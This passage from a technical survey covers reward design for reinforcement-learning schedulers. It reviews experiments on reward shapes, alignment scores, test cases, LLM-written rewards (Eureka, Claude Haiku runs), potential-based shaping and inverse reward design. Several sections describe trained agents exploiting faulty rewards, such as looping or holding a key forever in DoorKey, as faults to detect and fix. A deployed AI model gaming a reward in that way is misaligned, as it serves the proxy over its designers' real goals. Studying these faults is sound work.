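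Let $w$ be an order's waiting time on a scale from 0 to 1. The first reward gave 1 for no wait, 0.5 for a wait of up to 0.3, and 0 for anything longer. The next three used the curves $1-w$, $(1-w)^2$ and $2^{1-w}-1$. By the end, Wegmann and colleagues had tested 117 rewards. These are some of the results they give:

| Reward | Mean wait (days) | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst examples shown | 42.3 | 13.5% |
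| First reward, in categories | 16.3 | 42.7% |
| $(1-w)^2$ | about 16 | about 48% |
| $(1-\text{mean } w)^3$, the best | 12.8 | 49.5% |

Among the first four rewards, the shape of the curve made little difference. Mixing in a reward at the end of the episode made the results worse, and giving a reward only at the end made them worse still. Strong penalties for illegal actions also did a lot of harm. That may be because an illegal choice had no effect on the plan, since the agent just had to choose again, so the penalty made the agent concentrate on a harmless mistake.

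Stretching the reward's range from 0–1 to 0–16 also hurt performance. If this was done by multiplying every reward by 16, it didn't change which policy was best, so the harm came from its effect on training, as it did when Wong and Campajola multiplied their rewards by 100.

### How much the 117 rewards prove

The fall from 42.3 to 12.8 days mostly shows how much damage a bad reward can do. The best reward saved 3.5 days compared with the first, and even that is probably an overestimate, because Wegmann and colleagues apparently chose the best reward on the same five benchmark sets they used to report its performance. If 117 rewards differed only by chance, the best would still look about two and a half standard deviations better than the average. Repeating each plan ten times doesn't solve this, because the repeats all use the same trained agent and don't measure how much results would vary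 between training runs. A designer could choose the reward on three of the sets and report results on the other two.

The formula for the best reward is also ambiguous, because it contains the *mean* waiting time and it is unclear when the agent receives it. There are several possible readings:

- If the mean covers the finished plan and the agent receives the reward once, this is an end-of-episode reward. It would then contradict the finding that such rewards did worse.
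- If the agent receives it after every order, based on the mean so far, early waits count again and again. With a straight line in place of the cube, a wait for the first of 30 orders would count about 120 times as much as the same wait for the last.
- If "mean" is a slip and the formula uses each order's own wait, this is simply a steeper version of $(1-w)^2$.

These versions can rank plans differently. Suppose two orders can wait 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 each. The mean wait is the same, so a reward based on the finished plan's mean scores both plans equally. Subtracting each order's wait from 1, cubing the results and adding them gives 1.22 for the uneven plan and 1.02 for the even one, so this version favors making one customer wait longer. Anyone reusing the winning reward would need to know which version won.

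Changing one decision at a time can also miss how decisions interact. A penalty of 1 is large next to a reward between 0 and 1 but small next to one between 0 and 16, so the best penalty depends on the reward's range. The comparison between KPIs also reflects differences in inputs, because agents rewarded for on-time delivery received information about due dates, while those rewarded based on waiting time received information about waits.

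Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one use case, that their search may not find the best reward, and that it took a lot of computing and manual work. They also don't compare the agent with a simple planning rule, so it is hard to tell whether 12.8 days is a good result.

### Ranking schedules by reward and by KPI

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training an agent on it. The check requires a program that calculates the reward and a dozen or so schedules for the same orders, which could come from past weeks, priority rules and half-trained agents. The designer ranks the schedules by return and compares the result with a ranking by the KPI or by an experienced planner.

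Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. For every pair of schedules, the designer notes which one the person prefers and which one has the higher return. Let $P$ be the number of pairs on which they agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y$ those that tie only for the person. The score is

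$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The three-job example from the first section has six possible orders, which form 15 pairs. Suppose the factory wants to minimize total tardiness, but the reward is minus total flow time. The reward and tardiness rank one pair the same way and ten pairs in opposite ways. Two pairs tie only under the reward and two tie only on tardiness, so the score is $-9/13$, or about −0.69. If the agent also loses 3 points for each hour of tardiness, the two rankings agree on 11 pairs and disagree on none, and the score rises to 0.85.

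A reward can score high and still have a serious fault, because the score counts every pair equally. Suppose a reward ranks 12 schedules perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 55 pairs right and 11 wrong, for a score of 0.67. An agent trained on this reward would aim for the worst schedule. Muslimani and colleagues' example also scores 0.67, but there the reward only swaps two neighbours in a list of four, ranking a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked. It therefore helps to check the top of the ranking as well as the score.

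Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the score if the schedules in each pair start from the same state. If one starts with an empty shop and the other with a full one, their returns shift by different amounts and their order may change.

A few examples are enough to compute the score if they are varied. In the Hungry Thirsty environment, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200. But no sample includes every behavior the agent might find during training, and proxy rewards usually fail on behaviors the sample missed.

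Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the reward that led to better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw a score based on an "expert" ranking. That ranking came from the task's performance measure, so the score was bound to be informative. A factory can produce a ranking the same way if its simulator calculates the KPI, but one based on a planner's judgement would be less consistent.

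*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. For 15 pairs of landings, everyone saw which one an expert preferred and the returns their own weights gave. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

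The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The spread in the group without the score is what we would see if one participant succeeded completely and four failed completely. The score also didn't save much work. Practitioners adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

### Loops and deliberately bad policies

Ranking ordinary schedules won't reveal a loop such as endless rework, because no sensible schedule contains one. To find loops, the designer can list every way of returning to an earlier situation, such as rework, cancelled moves or a transporter going back and forth, and add up the rewards around each loop. For a small shop, a program can do this for every state. If a loop's total is positive, the designer then compares looping with finishing, as described in the section on bonuses.

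If a trained agent behaves oddly, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends changing one of its runs just enough to remove the odd behaviour. If the original run has a higher return than the changed one, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

Designers can also test a reward by writing deliberately bad policies and checking how they score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems that write rewards automatically, includes two such policies for a simulated humanoid. They scored about as well as successful trained agents on the rewards for walking and crawling, although one hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place. For a dispatcher, the scripts might send every part to rework, start every order and finish none, or never run the longest job. If any script earns nearly as high a return as a decent priority rule, the reward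 needs fixing. The test takes only minutes, but it catches only the tricks that the designer thinks of.

### Test cases for a reward

Programmers often write small tests before they write the code that must pass them. Jaensch, Kübler and colleagues applied this idea to production systems in *Test-Driven Reward Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to Wegmann and colleagues, the designer develops the reward in small steps and checks each one against test cases.

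Designers can test a reward function on a situation where the right choice is obvious. Suppose a machine has five hours left in the shift. It can run five one-hour jobs that aren't due for weeks, or three of them and a two-hour job that is already a week late. Everyone in the factory would choose to run the late job. A reward of 1 per finished job fails this test because it gives 5 points for skipping the late job and only 4 for running it. The agent in Farwick and Schwede's review that neglected later orders had a similar problem, which such a test could have exposed before training.

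Other tests can check for the faults described in earlier sections. A schedule should keep its rank when the program records times in minutes instead of hours. A job that becomes late and finishes between two decisions should still incur a penalty. Holding back the last job of a batch should never raise the return. The designer can rerun all of these tests after every change to the reward, since fixing one fault can easily bring back another.

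Passing the tests shows only that the reward ranks those few situations correctly. In Hungry Thirsty, most of the experts' rewards would have passed a test with food and water in neighbouring corners. The tests should therefore include the hardest layouts and the busiest weeks.

### Measuring results outside the reward

Kuhnle and colleagues recommend checking the KPIs as well as the return. This is easier if the program records the KPIs, each term of the reward and any shaping separately during training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting the return with and without shaping. A return was reported for only three of the eight shaped driving rewards that it studied in detail. For the other five, readers couldn't tell whether collisions came from a poor reward or from incomplete training.

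Designers also need a baseline for the KPIs. Farwick and Schwede list four common rules: first in, first out; earliest due date; shortest processing time; and longest processing time. Running all four in the simulator before training gives the KPI values that the agent has to beat. Scoring the rules with the reward function, as suggested earlier for diagnosing a trained agent, can also reveal before training that the reward is a poor proxy.

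### Explaining a scheduler's choices

Some researchers examine the trained agent itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* does this for the agent that chooses among eight products in a model of a German household appliance maker's production line. The agent's main penalty, which its designers call "criticality", is the demand-to-buffer ratio that replaced idle time. A second penalty applies to switching the machine from one product to another.

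The researchers derived predictions from these penalties. A low buffer should make the agent more likely to produce that product, and so should having just produced it, because this avoids a changeover. They tested the predictions with two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. DeepSHAP estimates how far each input moved the network's output from its average. Input × Gradient multiplies the input $x_i$ by the sensitivity of the output $S$ to it:

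$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

The data covered about 100 decisions, and the agent made only four of the eight products. For the product it made most often, Input × Gradient assigned −0.17 to that product's own buffer, +0.12 to the buffer of a competing product, and +0.10 to having just made the same product, all as predicted. DeepSHAP matched the predictions more often overall than Input × Gradient. It also matched them in a second week of data, where Input × Gradient gave contradictory results.

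This kind of check could expose an agent that ignores buffers or reacts to an irrelevant input. But the predictions were hard to disprove, because opposite results could both be explained. If having just made a product raised the chance of making it again, the explanation was that the agent was avoiding a changeover, and if it lowered the chance, that another product had become critical. A stricter test would specify the buffer levels, the demand and the product the agent should choose in advance.

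Even a perfect match would show only that the agent follows its reward, which is based on criticality, and criticality can differ from the risk of idle time. Suppose product A needs another 200 units over the next day and its buffer will last 10 hours, while product B needs only 5 units but its buffer will last one hour. Criticality is 20 for A (200/10) and 5 for B (5/1), although B will run out nine hours sooner. The designers added another penalty for buffers that would last less than 30 minutes, but it would not apply to B for another half hour. An explanation method could confirm that the agent prefers A because of its higher criticality, but this would not expose the fault in the reward. To find it, the designers would have to rank some simulated weeks by total criticality and by hours of idle time, and see whether the two orders agree.

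## Rewards written by language models or learned from people

Even experts often write faulty rewards, so some researchers have a language model write the reward code, and others infer the reward from people's behavior or preferences. These methods reduce the designer's work, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Eureka's search for better reward code

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the cycle of writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward. They gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, with the reward code left out. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, a program trained an agent on each, and a separate fitness function scored the agents. GPT-4 then received the best of the 16 and a summary of how each of its terms and the fitness score had changed during training, and wrote 16 new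 versions. After five rounds, the search kept the reward with the highest score.

The generated rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings suited the experts' rewards, which made the comparison harder for Eureka in that respect. But Eureka ran five such searches for each task, a total of 400 reward functions per task, far more than most engineers could try. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores instead of the summary, the average result on nine of the tasks was 28.6% lower.

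Eureka turns a measure of success into a reward that an agent can learn from, but the designer must still supply the measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure, called the fitness function, may not match what people want. In one test, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting running style, though slightly slower, to the one with the best fitness score.

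A factory would probably use a KPI as the fitness function. If it chose the share of orders delivered on time, the search would favour rewards that don't depend on how late an order is. The search could also take a lot of computing time. Some of Kuhnle and colleagues' dispatching agents took about a day to train, so training 400 of them would take about 400 days on one computer, or five days on 80.

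### Why generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treated reward writing as debugging. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote rewards for 13 tasks: nine grid worlds, two reaching tasks for robot arms and two tasks in which a simulated body runs or hops. In one condition, the model had a single attempt. In another, a program gave an agent a trial training run (500 episodes in the grid worlds), then sent the model the code, results and any warnings, for up to three rounds. All agents learned with PPO.

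Two faults were common in the single attempts. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call "reward flooding", small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for the task. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The second fault was getting details of the simulator wrong, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using data fields that didn't exist. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to help.

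The program based its warnings on simple thresholds. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent's success rate was below 20%, it warned of reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, it warned that the shaping was too weak. A third warning, for stalled learning, required more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not appear in a 500-episode trial.

In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key forever gives a discounted return of $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, four times the reward for opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The final version removed the reward for holding the key and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps, and the agent succeeded 99% of the time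 after full training.

The table shows average success rates over ten runs for some of the grid worlds.

| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

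Revision helped a lot on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, which have clear stages to reward. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. Extra training time doesn't explain the gains, because agents without shaping succeeded only 4.7% of the time on DoorKey when they trained for as many episodes in total.

The warnings may not explain the gains either, because the prompt for revisions also contained a general list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings and sent back only the results, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap between this version and the full method could be due to chance.

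They then gave three models a complete description of the simulator and the list of mistakes from the start:

| Model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between the first attempt and the revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The complete description also eliminated the invalid actions and non-existent data fields. A designer should therefore probably start by documenting the simulator well. A small Eureka-style search, with the same number of model calls and training episodes, did about as well as the warnings. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor with Haiku, though these differences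 could also be due to chance.

The warnings did harm on the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of around 2,000 and warned of reward hacking every time. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Changing the warnings stopped these false alarms but brought no clear improvement. A dispatching agent judged on average tardiness has no natural success rate either. The designer could define success as beating the earliest-due-date rule, but that would mean choosing part of the specification by hand again.

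### Letting a model supply only the potential

The rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiments could change which policy is best, because they did not have to be differences of potentials. If a model supplies only the potential, the shaping theorem applies, so even a wrong potential can lengthen training but not change which policy is best.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, chose the image closer to the goal from each pair of camera images. A neural network learned to give the chosen images higher scores, and the rescaled score served as the potential. They kept the potential below 0.9 so that the reward of 1 for reaching the goal would always exceed it.

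The models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and many of their choices were wrong. On the four table-top tasks, one model was right 48–59% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. On the three kitchen tasks, another model was right 60–75% of the time.

Even so, the agents learned faster than with the goal reward alone on the five tasks where the choices were better than chance, and slightly faster on the other two. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential, it helped about as much on two of the five tasks but kept agents from learning good policies on the other three. This is fairly direct evidence that the potential-based form helps, although each result comes from only five runs.

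They also measured the effect of wrong choices by replacing the model with a program that made a fixed share of mistakes. On a door-opening task, learning was clearly faster once at least 60% of the choices were right. When fewer than half were right, the agents tended to start out worse than with the goal reward alone, but they still learned to open the door, even when every choice was wrong. This task was easy enough for an agent to find the goal by exploring. On a harder one, a misleading potential could keep the agent from finding the goal before training ends.

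*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a similar role for a language model. The model divides a task into subgoals and scores from 0 to 1 how close the current state is to completing the current subgoal. The paper checks the guarantee on a problem with three states but doesn't test whether the potential speeds up learning. The training runs were done without shaping because making two model calls per step would have taken weeks on the available computers.

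The proposed formula also has a gap. With $g$ as the current subgoal, the shaping reward is

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g).$$

When the agent completes $g$ and moves on to the next subgoal $g'$, the following step subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$ instead of the $\Phi(s',g)$ that the agent has just received. If the scores are 1 for the completed subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps a bonus of 1, before discounting. If a revised plan brings the old subgoal back, the agent could collect the bonus again. Using $\gamma\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$ would fix this. The three-state check couldn't detect the problem because it didn't include a change of subgoal.

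With either method, the original reward still defines the task, so if a factory rewards its agent for the wrong KPI, even a perfect potential will only help the agent learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Working backwards from a planner's schedules

An experienced planner may make good decisions without being able to write down the objective behind them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that objective from the decisions. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) defines the task as finding a reward function that would produce a given set of expert demonstrations in a Markov decision process that lacks one.

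In the three-job example, suppose the planner tries to lose as few points as possible, at 1 point per hour of total flow time and $w$ points per hour of tardiness. As the section on weights showed, the order A-C-B is best only when $w$ is between 0.5 and 2. An observer who sees the planner choose A-C-B can infer that $w$ lies in this range, and decisions about other jobs would narrow it further.

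More data can't remove all the ambiguity. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any schedule, because all schedules are then equally good. Adding potential-based shaping to the planner's true reward doesn't change which schedules are best, so the observer can't tell the shaped reward from the true one. The method needs further assumptions, such as a short list of KPIs that the planner might care about.

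Planners' habits are a more practical problem. Suppose the planner runs the shortest job first because the shop has always done so. The order is then A-B-C, and the method infers that $w$ is below 0.5. An agent trained on this reward would deliver C six hours late, although the planner may never have considered whether that was worth it. If the planner chose C-B-A, no positive $w$ would explain it, since C-A-B has the same tardiness and less flow time. The method must then either allow for mistakes by the planner or look for a goal missing from the formula, and the schedule alone doesn't show which is right.

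### Asking which schedule is better

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that demonstrations require a person who already knows how to do the task nearly as well as possible. It proposes learning a reward from feedback on results instead, and training the agent on that reward. This assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. A planner might well see which of two completed weeks went better without knowing how to plan the better one, though comparing schedules with hundreds of jobs could also be difficult.

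A common way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Müller and Kudenko also used for their images. It gives each schedule $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that a person prefers schedule $i$ to schedule $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. If a planner prefers C-A-B to A-C-B in 8 out of 10 comparisons, the scores should differ by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. With flow time and tardiness weighted as before, C-A-B scores $-26$ and A-C-B scores $-(22+2w)$, so $2w-4=1.39$ and $w\approx2.7$. If the planner made the same choice 9 times out of 10, $w$ would be about 3.1. But that planner may only be more consistent, rather than more concerned about lateness. Comparisons of other schedules can help to distinguish these explanations.

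The learned reward is itself a proxy, and its scores may be wrong for schedules that nobody has compared. For example, some of Müller and Kudenko's agents learned poor policies when the learned score was used directly as their reward. Collecting new comparisons as the agent changes helps, but takes up the planners' time.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a designer has already written. They treat it as evidence about the goal, but only for the situations the designer had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights the designer really wants, and $\phi$ the quantities that the weights multiply, such as hours. The method assumes that

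$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi \mid \tilde w\,]\big),$$

where the expectation is over what an agent trained on $\tilde w$ does in the designer's test environment. Designers are therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

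Suppose a designer tests a dispatcher in a simulator where each part can go to a fast machine, which takes 2 hours, or a slow one, which takes 5. The written reward is −1 per hour. Before seeing it, an observer thinks it equally likely that each hour is really worth −1 or +1 (perhaps because slow work is more careful). The designer could have written either reward, and $\beta=1$. If the true value is −1, the probability of writing −1 is

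$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-5}}\approx0.95,$$

and if the true value is +1, it is only 0.05. The written reward is therefore strong evidence that long processing times are bad.

Later, the factory starts to make coated parts, and the fast machine uses water. The written reward has no term for wet coatings. Suppose the true value of wetting a coating could be −20, 0 or +20 points. The simulator contained no coated parts, so all three values would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward gives no reason to prefer any of them. An agent that takes the written reward literally chooses the fast machine, which scores −2 points, over the slow one, which scores −5. An agent that averages over the three possible values makes the same choice. An agent that prepares for the worst compares −22 for the fast machine with −5 for the slow one, and chooses the slow one.

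Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of caution in a grid world. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and targets, while the test maps also had lava. Cautious agents avoided the lava reliably when the program could identify each type of terrain. They did less well when they relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes misclassified it as a target. The rewards in these experiments came from the researchers' program, not from real designers, whose mistakes might follow a pattern.

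Caution also makes the agent avoid good surprises. If wetting the coating improved it, the agent would never find out. The choice can also depend on how the programmer describes the new situation. If the program counted coatings kept dry instead of coatings wetted, with the same three possible values, the slow machine would have the worst case, −25 points, and the agent would choose the fast one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this sensitivity and suggest asking the designer further questions when the agent is uncertain.

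*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed such questions. The method has the designer choose between reward functions, and selects the comparisons that should provide the most information about the true goal. It worked substantially better than the original method in their test environments. The designer no longer has to think of every situation in advance, but still has to provide a set of possible goals that includes roughly the right one.

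### Evidence from factories

Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review found no rewards learned from people, but researchers have begun to try related methods since the period it covered. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) is an industrial case study in inferring what planners are trying to achieve. Inverse optimisation, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, searches for an objective under which the observed plans would be optimal.

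In *Learning Distributed Scheduling via LLM-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues combine a language model with reinforcement learning to divide jobs among several factories. They argue that simple hand-written rewards make it hard to identify which decisions mattered. Yeganeh and colleagues mention another system in which a language model changes the reward during training. There is still little published evidence on whether such rewards improve a factory's KPIs more than carefully designed hand-written ones.

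Some researchers have the language model write the dispatching rule itself instead of a reward. *LLM-Assisted Automatic Dispatching Rule Design for Dynamic Flexible Assembly Flow Shop Scheduling* (2026) reports 11.1% better performance than the second-best method on 480 simulated instances with different workloads, resources and disturbances. *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea to production and automated guided vehicles, using records of simulated events to revise the rules. Engineers can read such a rule before using it, which is harder with a neural network. But someone still has to choose the score used to compare the rules.
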